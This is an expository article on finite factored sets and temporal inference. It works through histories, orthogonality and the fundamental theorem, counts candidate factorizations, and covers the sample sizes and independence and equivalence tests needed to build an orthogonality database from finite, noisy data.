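# Learning factored sets from finite, noisy data

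## Factored sets and the steps from data to a conclusion about time

A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds together with one way of writing it as a product of independent parts, much as one can write 12 as 3 × 4. Scott Garrabrant (2021) introduced these objects in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. He uses them for temporal inference, which means working out, from probabilities alone, which features of a situation come before which others. His method starts from a list of the distinguishable results of a repeated trial and the probability of each, rather than from a list of variables. This is its main difference from the usual statistical methods for finding causes.

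The theory assumes the probabilities are known exactly, and it treats two variables as either exactly independent or dependent. Real data come from a limited number of trials and an instrument that sometimes records the wrong thing, and there are far more candidate structures than anyone could check by hand. How well the inference works under these conditions is a separate question from whether the theorems are true, but the difficulties are hard to locate without first understanding the exact theory.

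### Why do without a list of variables

The established approach goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and uses causal graphs. Each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and no chain of arrows returns to its start. Such a graph implies certain independences, which can be found with a rule called d-separation. A walk between two nodes may follow arrows in either direction, and a node on it is a collider if two of the walk's arrowheads meet there. Given a set Z of variables with known values, a walk carries dependence if all its colliders are in Z and all its other nodes are outside Z. Two nodes are d-separated given Z if no such walk connects them, which happens exactly when they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Matthias Mayer, 2025) describes causal discovery as applying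 this rule in reverse, with the analyst collecting all the independences among the variables and keeping the graphs whose d-separations match them.

Garrabrant objects to the starting point of Pearl's method, which takes as input a collection of variables as well as their joint probabilities. Its conclusions depend a good deal on which variables are chosen. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason correctly about the wrong variables.

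Admitting every variable that can be defined on the outcomes might avoid the choice, but graphs are poorly suited to this because many of those variables are deterministic functions of one another. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of measurements, their mean, and a noisy reading of the mean. The measurements add no information about the reading once you know the mean, and the mean adds none once you know the measurements, because you can compute it from them. Under d-separation, these two independences would together imply that the reading is independent of the measurements and the mean jointly, which is false. So no graph on these variables has d-separations that match the independences exactly.

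Rohin Shah, who summarized the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, explains its appeal by contrasting neural networks, which find their own features in raw data, with existing models of causal inference, which assume the features are given. In *Finite Factored Sets*, the edited transcript of an introductory talk, Garrabrant says his broader motive is to become less confused about intelligence, optimization and agency, as part of working out how to align advanced AI.

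### Partitions, factorizations and histories

Suppose each trial produces two bits. The outcome set, which contains the observably distinct results, is then Ω = {00, 01, 10, 11}. A partition of Ω divides it into non-overlapping parts and plays the role of a variable, with one part for each value. The first bit is the partition X = {{00, 01}, {10, 11}}, and the second bit is Y = {{00, 10}, {01, 11}}. A third partition, V = {{00, 11}, {01, 10}}, is the exclusive-or of the bits, X xor Y, which is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ. By this definition, V is as much a variable as X or Y. Ω has fifteen partitions in all, including the trivial one that puts every outcome into a single part.

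A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions such that choosing one part from each picks out exactly one element. These partitions are called factors, and each must have at least two parts. Shah's example is a menu of chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, sprite and strawberry sorbet. Type of food (drink, savory or dessert) and temperature (hot or cold) together make a factorization, because each of the six combinations describes exactly one item. Starting letter and number of words also make a factorization, but starting letter and temperature do not, because lasagna and lava cake are both hot and begin with L.

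The two-bit set has four factorizations. Any two of X, Y and V form one, and the fourth has a single factor that separates all four outcomes. The number of factorizations grows very fast as the set gets larger.

A factored set is a set S together with one factorization of it. The factors must be independent under any permitted probability distribution, so the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of the parts it belongs to. Factors therefore differ from the nodes of a causal graph, which are usually dependent.

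The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Under the factorization {X, V}, the history of X is {X} and the history of V is {V}. The history of Y is {X, V}, because computing the second bit requires knowing both the first bit and whether the two agree. Under the factorization {X, Y}, the history of Y is {Y} and the history of V is {X, Y}. A smallest set always exists, because if two sets of factors each determine a variable, their intersection does too. Proofs rely mainly on three other facts. The history of a pair of variables is the union of their histories. If one variable can be computed from another, its history is a subset of the other's. Only a constant has an empty history.

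Two variables are orthogonal when their histories share no factor. X is before Y when the history of X is a subset of the history of Y, and strictly before Y when it is a proper subset. Under {X, V}, X and V are each strictly before Y, and neither is before the other.

Calling this order "time" needs some justification, because its definition doesn't involve a clock. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues interpret a variable's history as the set of sources of randomness it depends on. If the factors' values are determined one at a time, in any order, a variable whose history is contained in another's is never determined later than the other. Shah compares histories to past light cones in physics: when one event causes another, the past of the cause lies within the past of the effect. Under an equivalent definition that doesn't use histories, X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to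 Y is orthogonal to X. Unlike time in the ordinary sense, the relation always puts a coarse summary of a variable before the variable itself, because the summary can be computed from the variable.

### What changes when two coins match

Conditioning on an event means discarding every element outside it, and the definition of history no longer works after that. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues show why with two independent coins, each of which is a factor. Suppose one learns that the coins match, so that only the event C = {00, 11} remains. The first coin still determines itself, so under the old definition its history would contain only that coin, and likewise for the second. Their histories would share no factor, so the coins would count as orthogonal, even though each coin now determines the other.

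To fix this, we require not only that a set J of factors determine the variable within C, but also that C be a rectangle with respect to J. This means that combining the values of the factors in J from any element of C with the values of the remaining factors from any other element always gives an element of C. Equivalently, C = C_J × C_rest, where C_J and C_rest are the sets of value combinations that occur within C for the factors in J and for the remaining factors. The first coin alone fails this test, because combining its value in 00 with the second coin's value in 11 gives 01, which is not in C. Both coins together pass, so given C, each coin's history consists of both coins, and the coins are not orthogonal.

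Shah explains this as requiring that we can change any factor outside the history, to a value that occurs somewhere in the evidence, without contradicting the evidence. For three-bit strings with each bit as a factor, the history of the first bit is normally just the first bit. If we learn that all three bits are equal, the history must also include the other two, because changing either alone would break the equality. If we learn only that the first two are equal, the history includes the second bit but not the third.

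X and Y are orthogonal given a third variable Z when, for every value of Z, their histories given that value share no factor. Conditioning can remove an overlap as well as create one. In the example of three-bit strings, suppose X is the pair of first and second bits and Y is the pair of first and third bits. Both histories contain the first bit, so X and Y are not orthogonal. Given the first bit, X's history shrinks to the second bit and Y's to the third, so X and Y become orthogonal. This is why conditional orthogonality can serve the same purpose as d-separation in graphs. Later papers call conditional orthogonality structural independence.

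### Models that contain more than the data show

A process may have structure that is not visible in its outcomes, so Garrabrant considers factored set models of Ω as well as factorizations of Ω itself. A factored set model consists of a factored set S and a function f from S to Ω, and several elements of S may map to the same outcome. Any partition of Ω gives a partition of S, which groups together the elements that f sends to the same part of Ω. The history of the original partition is then computed in S.

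Whether it rained and whether the sidewalk is wet are dependent variables, so they cannot both be factors of one factored set. Shah instead uses three factors, which can be independent of each other: whether it rained, whether the sidewalk would get wet if it rained, and whether it would get wet if it did not. These give S eight elements, two for each of the four visible outcomes, because we cannot observe what would have happened in the weather that did not occur. The history of "rain" contains only the first factor, while the history of "wet" contains all three, so rain is strictly before wet.

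Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues turn this into a general method. For each node of a causal graph, they introduce one factor for every combination of values that the node's parents can take. They prove that two sets of nodes are d-separated in the graph exactly when they are orthogonal in the resulting model, with or without conditioning, and that one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before it. The newer framework therefore covers causal graphs of this kind. It also covers cases that no graph captures, such as the list of measurements with its mean.

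Reproducing the probabilities is easy when hidden structure is allowed, because every distribution has a model with a single factor that lists all the outcomes. The candidate models differ in which variables they make orthogonal, and Garrabrant collects that information in an orthogonality database. The database consists of two lists, O and N, whose entries are triples of partitions of Ω. A triple (X, Y, Z) in O means that X and Y are orthogonal given Z, and a triple in N means that they are not. For an unconditional statement, Z is the partition with a single part. A model fits the database if it satisfies every entry. One variable is before another according to the database if it is before the other in every model that fits, including models with hidden structure. A complete database for four outcomes would cover 15³ = 3,375 triples, but a database need not be complete, and a couple of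 entries are sometimes enough to infer an order.

### The fundamental theorem

What connects histories with probabilities is a result that Garrabrant named the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent. In full, for every such distribution P and all parts x, y and z of the three partitions,

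P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z).

The easier half of this result is that if X and Y depend on separate factors, and the factors are independent, then X and Y are independent too. The rectangle condition keeps this true under conditioning. The harder half is that nothing else makes X and Y independent, with or without conditioning, under every permitted distribution.

Garrabrant's proof works with polynomials, and the two-bit set gives the flavor of it. Take X and V as the factors. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of the two values of X, and q₀ and q₁ those of V. Then P(X=0 and Y=0) is p₀q₀, and P(Y=0) is p₀q₀ + p₁q₁. The gap between the joint probability and the product that independence would require is

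P(X=0 and Y=0) − P(X=0) · P(Y=0) = p₀p₁(q₀ − q₁).

Because X and Y share a factor, this expression is not zero in general. For orthogonal variables, the corresponding expression cancels term by term, whatever the probabilities. In the general proof, Garrabrant breaks such polynomials into irreducible pieces and shows that they cancel fully only if the histories are disjoint.

But the expression is zero when q₀ = q₁, that is, when V behaves like a fair coin. X and Y are then independent although they share a source of randomness. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues discuss the same coincidence for two fair coins and their exclusive-or, and remark that it disappears if one coin has a 51% chance of landing on one side. They name the wrong pair. If the first coin is biased and the second is fair, the first coin stays independent of the exclusive-or, while the second becomes dependent on it, with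 joint probabilities that differ by 0.005 from the products of the separate probabilities. Their general point still holds, and they prove a strong form of it: an independence that holds throughout even a small open region of the permitted distributions must come from orthogonality.

Their 2024 paper restates the theorem for factored space models, with random variables in place of partitions and a shorter proof. Mayer's paper, revised in 2025, extends it from finite sets to general probability spaces. A continuous variable typically takes any single value with probability zero, so one cannot simply condition on each value. Mayer lets the history vary with the outcome and fixes a reference distribution to settle which events are negligible. The rectangle condition does not carry over unchanged. Mayer constructs a variable whose every value corresponds to a rectangle, yet the two factors are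 dependent given that variable. In one version, two events have conditional probabilities whose product is about 0.258, while the conditional probability that both occur is about 0.254.

### Two bits, worked through

The smallest interesting inference uses the two-bit outcome set with these probabilities:

| Outcome | X (first bit) | Y (second bit) | V = X xor Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
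| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 81% |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9% |

X is 0 with probability 1% + 9% = 10%. V is 0 in outcomes 00 and 11, which also have a total probability of 1% + 9% = 10%. If X and V were independent, both would be 0 with probability 10% × 10% = 1%, which is the probability of 00, the only outcome where both are 0. The other three combinations also match, with 10% × 90% = 9% for two of them and 90% × 90% = 81% for the third, so X and V are independent.

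X and Y are dependent. Y is 0 with probability 82%, so if X and Y were independent, the outcome 00 would have probability 8.2% rather than 1%. By the same arithmetic, Y and V are also dependent.

An analyst who had only X and Y would find them dependent but could conclude nothing more, since an arrow from X to Y, an arrow from Y to X and a hidden common cause can each explain a dependence. Adding V would help, because two independent variables that both depend on a third indicate a collider. But the graph method gives no reason to include V. Garrabrant's method includes it automatically, because V is one of the fifteen partitions.

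The proof that X comes strictly before Y uses only two entries in the database. O states that X and V are orthogonal, and N states that V is not orthogonal to itself, meaning that V is not constant. In any model that fits the database, whatever its size, h(X), h(Y) and h(V) denote the histories of X, Y and V.

1. Y and V together determine X, since flipping the second bit when the two bits disagree gives the first. So h(X) lies inside the union of h(Y) and h(V). (Garrabrant's printed proof has an intersection sign at this point, where the argument requires a union.)
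2. X and V are orthogonal, so h(X) contains nothing from h(V). It must therefore lie entirely inside h(Y), and X is before Y.
3. Exchange X and V in the argument. X and Y together determine V, and h(V) contains nothing from h(X), so h(V) lies inside h(Y) too.
4. V is not constant, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor belongs to h(Y) and not to h(X). Hence h(X) is strictly smaller than h(Y), and X is strictly before Y.

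The conclusion is not vacuously true, because Ω itself, with the factorization {X, V}, is a model that fits. X is also not constant, and if we add that fact to N, the same reasoning shows that V is strictly before Y. There are infinitely many models, but the proof works without listing them or limiting their size.

"Before" in this result can also be read as "more basic". Garrabrant borrows the predicates grue and bleen from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol could be 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green, and count as bleen if it is either blue and 0 or green and 1. Describing the symbol by its number and whether it is bleen loses no information, yet color and number seem the better concepts. The factored set gives some basis for this preference, because color and number are independent of each other and bleen is computed from both.

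The argument also works for variables other than bits. Mayer proves that if V₁ is structurally independent of V₁ + V₂, then the history of V₁ is contained in the history of V₂. The variables can be real numbers or elements of any group with a measurable operation, and exclusive-or is addition in the group with two elements. The proof is the one above in different notation. V₂ and the sum together determine V₁, and the history of V₁ shares no factors with the history of the sum.

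Garrabrant's other example needs conditional entries. It adds a third bit T to X and Y, and keeps V for whether X and Y agree. As before, X and V are orthogonal. T depends on each of X and V, but is orthogonal to each given Y, and Y does not completely determine T. These facts imply that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before T. His model has twelve elements for eight visible outcomes. Its factors are X, V and a hidden factor whose three settings make T equal to 0, 1 or Y. Given Y, the variables X and V determine each other, like the matching coins, so each has the history {X, V}. T's history given Y contains only the hidden factor, so it no longer overlaps with theirs.

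### From a sample to a conclusion

These examples gave the probabilities. Reaching a conclusion about time from data takes four steps, and the theory idealizes each one.

1. The sample. Someone repeats the trial and counts the outcomes. The theory replaces the counts with exact probabilities, as if the trials never ran out and nobody ever wrote down 10 for 11. In the two-bit example, 100 trials leave a 37% chance that the outcome 00 does not occur even once.

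2. The independence tests. For each triple of partitions the analyst compares the two sides of the equation in the fundamental theorem. In theory they are equal or they are not. Observed frequencies will seldom satisfy the equation exactly even when the true probabilities do, so in practice the analyst has to decide how large a gap to forgive.

3. The database. The verdicts on independence become declarations of orthogonality. For dependence this is sound, since orthogonal variables are independent in every permitted distribution and one counterexample settles the matter. Independence is less straightforward: the theorem concerns all permitted distributions, and the data come from one. Entering the independence of X and V in the list O therefore takes a further assumption, faithfulness, on which no independence is a numerical coincidence.

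4. The deduction. From the database the analyst derives what holds in every model that fits. The idealization here is a reasoner who always finds the proof if there is one. The two-bit proof takes four lines, but Garrabrant left open whether any general procedure can decide such questions.

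## How many candidate structures there are

An outcome set with four elements has four factorizations, while one with sixteen has 181,880,899,201. The number grows too quickly to check every candidate and keep the ones that fit, which would be the most direct way to learn structure from a distribution. However, most of the independence questions one can ask about a small outcome set have the same answer whatever the data, so nobody has to test them.

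### Factorizations of the outcome set

Choosing one part from each factor picks out exactly one element, so the numbers of parts in the factors multiply to n, the number of elements. A set of four elements can therefore have either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each.

To count the two-by-two factorizations of a four-element set, put one element in each cell of a grid with two rows and two columns. The rows are the parts of one factor and the columns are the parts of the other. There are 4! = 24 ways to place the elements. Swapping the two rows, swapping the two columns, or exchanging rows with columns gives the same factorization, because the order of the parts and the order of the factors don't matter. These swaps combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so each factorization appears eight times among the 24 placements, and there are 24 / 8 = 3 of them. The factorization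 with a single factor brings the total to four.

The same argument works for any n. Write n as a product of whole numbers greater than 1, ignoring their order, and place the elements in a grid with those dimensions. Reordering the parts of a factor with a parts gives a! equivalent placements, and exchanging m factors of the same size gives m! more for each one. The number of factorizations of that shape is therefore

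n! ÷ (the product of a! over all the factors × the product of m! over the different sizes).

The total is the sum over all the ways of writing n as a product, including n by itself, which contributes 1. *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021), an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives this formula with one subscript misprinted as an exponent. Garrabrant added the entry after he was surprised to find the sequence missing.

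| n | Shape | Calculation | Factorizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 4! / (2!² · 2!) | 3 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 6! / (2! · 3!) | 60 |
| 8 | 2 × 4 | 8! / (2! · 4!) | 840 |
| 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8! / (2!³ · 3!) | 840 |
| 16 | 2 × 8 | 16! / (2! · 8!) | 259,459,200 |
| 16 | 4 × 4 | 16! / (4!² · 2!) | 18,162,144,000 |
| 16 | 2 × 2 × 4 | 16! / (2!² · 2! · 4!) | 108,972,864,000 |
| 16 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 16! / (2!⁴ · 4!) | 54,486,432,000 |

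Adding 1 for the single-factor case gives totals of 4, 61, 1,681 and 181,880,899,201, which match the table in Garrabrant's original paper. Shah's six-item menu therefore has 61 factorizations.

A program that checked a billion candidates per second would take about three minutes to check every factorization of a set of sixteen outcomes, 39 days for twenty outcomes, and about 141,000 years for twenty-four.

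Very few of the candidates fit any given distribution. Suppose four independent coins with unrelated biases produce the sixteen outcomes. The factorization into the four coins fits, and so does any that groups coins into larger factors. There are 15 ways to group four coins, from all separate to all together. Barring numerical coincidences, nothing else fits, because independent variables must depend on different coins, and they can only recover the full outcome if each variable determines the results of all the coins it depends on. An exhaustive search would have to find these 15 among 182 billion candidates, which is a good reason to prefer methods that build up a factorization without listing the alternatives.

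### Prime numbers of outcomes

A prime number cannot be written as a product of smaller whole numbers, so a set with a prime number of elements has only the single-factor factorization. The number of factorizations therefore rises and falls as the set grows. It is 1 for sets of 11, 13 and 17 elements, but 13,638,241 for 12 elements, 8,648,641 for 14, 1,816,214,401 for 15, and 181,880,899,201 for 16.

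The count therefore depends on fairly clerical decisions about how to divide up the outcomes. If the person recording two bits adds a fifth category for results they couldn't read, all three factorizations into two factors disappear, even though the bits behave as before. Losing a category also eliminates them. In the two-bit example, 100 trials can easily miss the rare outcome 00, and an analyst who took the outcome set from the observed results would then have only three outcomes, which can't be factorized into two factors.

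This odd behavior comes from requiring the factors to partition Ω itself. It goes away once the model allows hidden structure, because a function can map a six-element product onto either five or six outcomes.

### Variables, and a comparison with graphs

Every partition of Ω is a variable, and the number of partitions of an n-element set is the nth Bell number. Each Bell number can be computed from the earlier ones, because a partition is determined by which elements lie outside the part containing a chosen element and how those elements are partitioned. With four elements, there are 1, 3, 3 and 1 ways to leave 0, 1, 2 and 3 elements outside that part, and sets of those sizes have 1, 1, 2 and 5 partitions. The total is 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 15. The same procedure gives 4,140 partitions for eight elements and 10,480,142,147 for sixteen.

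Few of these variables can be factors of Ω. All the parts of a factor have the same size, as Garrabrant remarks in his introductory talk. Of the 4,140 partitions of eight outcomes, 35 have two parts of four, 105 have four parts of two, and one separates all the outcomes, so only 141 qualify. The variable that is 1 when both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, cannot be a factor of the two-bit set, because its parts have one and three elements. It can still be a factor in a model with hidden structure.

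In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Garrabrant compared his approach with a causal graph on ten yes-or-no nodes. The nodes allow 1,024 possible worlds, and the number of variables on those worlds is the Bell number of 1,024, which has nearly two thousand digits. He called this number "obnoxiously huge" and gave it as part of the reason his theory has so few pictures.

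There are far fewer causal graphs. These are directed acyclic graphs, and OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* lists how many there are. The table compares these numbers with the counts for the outcomes that the same variables produce.

| Yes-or-no variables | Outcomes | Directed acyclic graphs | Factorizations of Ω | Partitions of Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
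| 3 | 8 | 25 | 1,681 | 4,140 |
| 4 | 16 | 543 | 181,880,899,201 | 10,480,142,147 |
| 5 | 32 | 29,281 | about 4.1 × 10³² | about 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

The comparison is slightly unfair because a graph arranges variables that somebody has already chosen, while a factorization also has to supply the variables. This difference accounts for most of the gap. Ten yes-or-no variables have about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, which is already too many to list. Their 1,024 joint outcomes have about 10²⁶³⁰ factorizations, counting only those with ten yes-or-no factors.

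### Which tests can come out either way

A complete orthogonality database has 3,375 triples (X, Y, Z) for four outcomes and about 71 billion for eight. Most of the corresponding independence tests don't need data.

Suppose every outcome has a positive probability. If X and Y are independent, the probability of any combination of their values is the product of two positive numbers, so at least one outcome must have that combination. In terms of partitions, every part of X overlaps every part of Y. Davoodi, Gerbner and colleagues (2018) call such partitions qualitatively independent in *On Clique Coverings of Complete Multipartite Graphs*. They note that two independent random variables can generate a pair of partitions if and only if the pair has this property. Garrabrant told Filan that he had worked with the same condition while developing his theory. Orthogonality is stronger because it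 also requires that one can change either variable without changing the other.

Two nonconstant variables have at least two values each, which makes at least four combinations. Four outcomes are just enough for one per combination. In the two-bit set, where V is the exclusive-or of the bits X and Y, the pairs that pass are X with Y, X with V, and Y with V. The same three pairs form the nontrivial factorizations.

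With only four outcomes, conditioning adds nothing to test. If Z is not constant, each of its parts has at most three outcomes, and two variables that both vary need at least four to be independent. So within a part, X and Y are independent if either is constant and dependent if both vary, whatever the probabilities. This leaves only 3 of the 3,375 triples with an answer that depends on the data, if we ignore the order of X and Y. The other answers can still be useful in a proof. The argument that X comes before Y used one of them, namely that V is not orthogonal to itself.

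We count the ways to assign eight outcomes to the cells of a grid so that no cell is empty, then divide by the number of relabelings, as with factorizations.

- Two values by two: there are 4⁸ − 4 · 3⁸ + 6 · 2⁸ − 4 = 40,824 assignments, and dividing by 8 gives 5,103 pairs.
- Two values by three: there are 191,520 assignments, and dividing by 2! · 3! = 12 gives 15,960 pairs.
- Two values by four: there are 8! = 40,320 assignments, and dividing by 2! · 4! = 48 gives 840 pairs.

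Two variables with three values each would need nine outcomes, so the total for eight outcomes is 21,903 pairs that could be independent, out of about 8.6 million pairs of partitions. The total is 3, 30, 255 and 2,310 for four, five, six and seven outcomes, so it grows steadily, unlike the number of factorizations. A set of five outcomes has only one factorization, but 30 pairs of variables on it could be independent, and a model with hidden structure can account for such an independence.

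Conditional tests also start to matter at this size, because a part of Z can now contain four or more outcomes. Garrabrant's three-bit example, in which X comes before Y and Y before T, relies on them. The 71 billion triples involve far fewer distinct tests, because a test given Z consists of one test within each part of Z, and the same part appears in many choices of Z. Counting each event and each pair of partitions of that event once gives 27,510 tests within events of four to seven outcomes. Adding the 21,903 unconditional tests gives 49,413, and these determine the results for all 71 billion triples.

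That is a manageable amount of computation, but running so many tests on one sample will produce some false results by chance. The tests also overlap heavily, because a distribution on eight outcomes has only seven free parameters. With sixteen outcomes, the computation is no longer manageable, because there are about 19 trillion unconditional pairs whose answer depends on the data.

### Models of unlimited size

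Counting factorizations of Ω understates the size of the search, because a conclusion about time has to hold in every model that fits the database, including models with hidden structure. There are infinitely many such models, because one can keep adding coins that have no effect on the outcome to any of them, and each coin doubles the size of the underlying set S.

Adding an irrelevant coin is harmless because the coin belongs to no visible variable's history, but many other enlargements do change the histories. With four outcomes and two-valued factors, the only two-factor models that can produce every outcome are the three factorizations of Ω. With three factors, S has eight elements, and there are 1,056 ways to map them onto the four outcomes, up to renaming the factors and their values. Shah's model of the rain and the sidewalk is one of them. With four factors, there are more than ten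 million.

Models built from causal graphs can be far larger, because the construction in Garrabrant and colleagues needs a separate factor for each node and each combination of its parents' values. Ten yes-or-no variables, each depending on all the earlier ones, require 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 factors. S then has 2¹⁰²³ elements, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷, although there are only 1,024 visible outcomes.

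A finite outcome set has only finitely many triples, so even infinitely many models produce only finitely many patterns of orthogonality. With four outcomes, all of which can occur, there are exactly four patterns. As in the two-bit proof, the history of X lies inside the union of the histories of Y and V. If X were orthogonal to both, its history would be empty and X would be constant. The same argument applies to Y and to V, so at most one of the three pairs can be orthogonal in any model. That leaves one pattern for each pair and one with no orthogonal pair, and each pattern matches one of the four factorizations of Ω.

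Infinitely many models share each pattern, and they can differ in their temporal order. When no pair is orthogonal, for example, X comes before Y in some models and after Y in others. Garrabrant knew of no size beyond which larger models stop adding new temporal relations. Without such a limit, checking models one by one can refute a claim that X comes before Y, by finding a model where it fails, but can never confirm it.

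## From a finite sample to a list of orthogonalities

For independence questions that only data can settle, Rohin Shah describes the practical check as whether P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y) holds approximately. Established statistical methods make "approximately" precise, and they apply directly to partitions, which are ordinary categorical variables. But the standard tests are designed to detect dependence, and an orthogonality database must also include positive findings of independence.

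### Testing one pair of variables

Suppose someone runs the two-bit trial 1,000 times and tabulates the first bit, X, against the exclusive-or of the bits, V:

| | V = 0 | V = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 14 (outcome 00) | 86 (outcome 01) | 100 |
| X = 1 | 86 (outcome 11) | 814 (outcome 10) | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Under independence, the expected count in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 1,000. The expected counts are therefore 10, 90, 90 and 810, and every observed count is off by 4. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by the expected count:

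χ² = 16/10 + 16/90 + 16/90 + 16/810 ≈ 1.98.

The likelihood-ratio statistic, G², is twice the sum of each observed count times the natural logarithm of its ratio to the expected count. Here it is 1.80. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) point out in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that G² is proportional to mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only under independence.

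If X and V are independent and the sample is large, both statistics follow nearly the same known distribution. For a two-by-two table, they then exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the usual rule is to reject independence when the statistic is above 3.84. Both statistics are well below that here.

To test independence given a third variable Z, the analyst makes one table for each value of Z and adds the statistics. The threshold rises with the number of tables, from 3.84 for a single two-by-two table to 26.3 for sixteen. The approximation behind these thresholds is poor when expected counts are small. *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (Aliakbarpour, Azizi and Stevens, 2026) notes that the chi-square test typically has no guaranteed error rates for a finite sample without restrictive assumptions.

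### Why failing to reject independence is not enough

A test can reject an independence that holds (a type I error) or fail to reject one that does not (a type II error). In the graph algorithms that Averin and colleagues survey, a type I error leaves a spurious edge between two variables, while a type II error deletes a real edge and can lead to wrong arrows elsewhere. Here, a type I error puts a false entry in N, the list of triples that are not orthogonal, and a type II error puts one in O, the list of triples that are.

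A false entry in O is usually worse than one in N. If the analyst wrongly puts X and V in N, the two-bit argument loses its premise and no order follows, but wrongly putting them in O lets the argument prove an order that may not exist. Garrabrant observes that temporal inference is monotonic, meaning that adding entries never removes a conclusion. Correct entries elsewhere therefore cannot remove the false conclusion, although they may contradict it.

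O can end up containing dependent pairs if we fill it the easiest way, by entering every pair for which the test fails to reject independence. The odds ratio compares the odds of V = 0 when X = 0 with the odds when X = 1, and under independence it equals 1. In the sample above it is (14 × 814) / (86 × 86) = 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 2.83. The counts are compatible with independence, but also with odds that nearly triple. A smaller sample would have made rejection even less likely, so an analyst who ran only ten trials could enter almost any pair in O.

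Garrabrant told Filan that if two variables look independent in a lot of data, it is reasonable to assume that they are orthogonal. How much data is enough depends on how weak a dependence one needs to rule out.

### How many trials the two-bit example needs

The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is convenient because it is 0 under independence and its standard error has a simple formula. Add the reciprocals of the four cell probabilities, divide by the number of trials n, and take the square root. With the true probabilities of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, this gives

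√((100 + 11.1 + 11.1 + 1.2) / n) ≈ √(123.5 / n).

The standard error is 0.35 at 1,000 trials and 0.11 at 10,000. A 95% interval for the odds ratio itself extends by a factor of about 2 in each direction at 1,000 trials and about 1.24 at 10,000.

The outcome 00 makes up only 1% of the trials but contributes 100 of the 123.5, or 81% of the variance. In 1,000 trials, its count averages 10 and typically varies by about 3, or nearly a third. The count for the outcome 10 averages 810 and typically varies by about 12, or only 1.5%. Since the odds ratio depends on proportional changes, most of its error comes from the rare outcome 00.

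Now suppose the true odds ratio is 1.2 and the separate probabilities of X and V stay the same. This raises the probability of 00 from 1% to about 1.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the dependence with a 5% test, the logarithm of 1.2, which is 0.182, must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Hence

n ≈ 2.80² × 123.5 / 0.182² ≈ 29,000.

With 1,000 trials the chance of detecting it is about 8%, and with 10,000 it is about 37%. If all four outcomes were equally likely, the sum of the reciprocals of their probabilities would be 16, and about 3,800 trials would be enough. But coincidental independences occur when probabilities are equal.

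The entries in N take far fewer trials to establish. X and Y depend on each other so strongly that a few dozen trials usually reveal the dependence. The other entry the proof needs, that V is not orthogonal to itself, requires only that both values of V occur. V is 0 in a tenth of the trials, so 44 trials give a 99% chance of seeing that value at least once.

Filan asked how the method could apply to something like his own life, which can't be repeated many times. Garrabrant replied that temporal inference makes most sense for a trial "that you can repeat an obnoxious number of times". Even two bits and one fairly weak dependence require tens of thousands of repetitions.

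### Equivalence testing and the choice of a tolerance

Equivalence testing makes dependence, rather than independence, the null hypothesis. The analyst chooses a tolerance, such as an odds ratio between 1/1.2 and 1.2, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true value lies outside it. To do this, the analyst computes a 90% confidence interval and declares the variables nearly independent only if the whole interval falls within the tolerance. A 90% interval keeps the chance of a wrong declaration to about 5%, because a true value outside the tolerance lies on only one side of it.

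With a small sample the interval is wide and the test fails, so running fewer trials no longer adds orthogonalities to O. In the sample of 1,000, the 90% interval runs from 0.93 to 2.56, so the test fails even with a tolerance of 2. The next table gives the number of trials needed for an 80% chance of passing when X and V are exactly independent.

| Largest odds ratio tolerated | Probability of 00 at that limit | Trials needed |
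|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.69% | 2,200 |
| 1.5 | 1.37% | 6,400 |
| 1.2 | 1.16% | 32,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.08% | 116,000 |

A tolerance of 1.01 would take nearly 11 million trials, and no finite number is enough for a tolerance of exactly 1. Drug regulators, who use equivalence tests to compare generic drugs with the originals, generally allow a ratio between 80% and 125%. Factored sets have no such convention, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one tolerance over another.

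A sensible way to build the database is to combine the two kinds of test. The analyst puts a pair into O if it passes the equivalence test, puts it into N if the ordinary test rejects independence, and leaves it out if neither happens. With the sample of 1,000 trials, the analyst would leave out X and V. Garrabrant also allows orthogonality data to come from sources other than a distribution, so an experimenter who knows that two separate devices produced two variables could enter the pair into O without a test.

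In a very large sample, a pair can satisfy both criteria. With a million trials, an odds ratio of 1.05 would be clearly different from 1 and well within a tolerance of 1.2. Read literally, the theory puts such a pair in N. An analyst who puts it in O relies on a graded version of orthogonality that the fundamental theorem does not cover.

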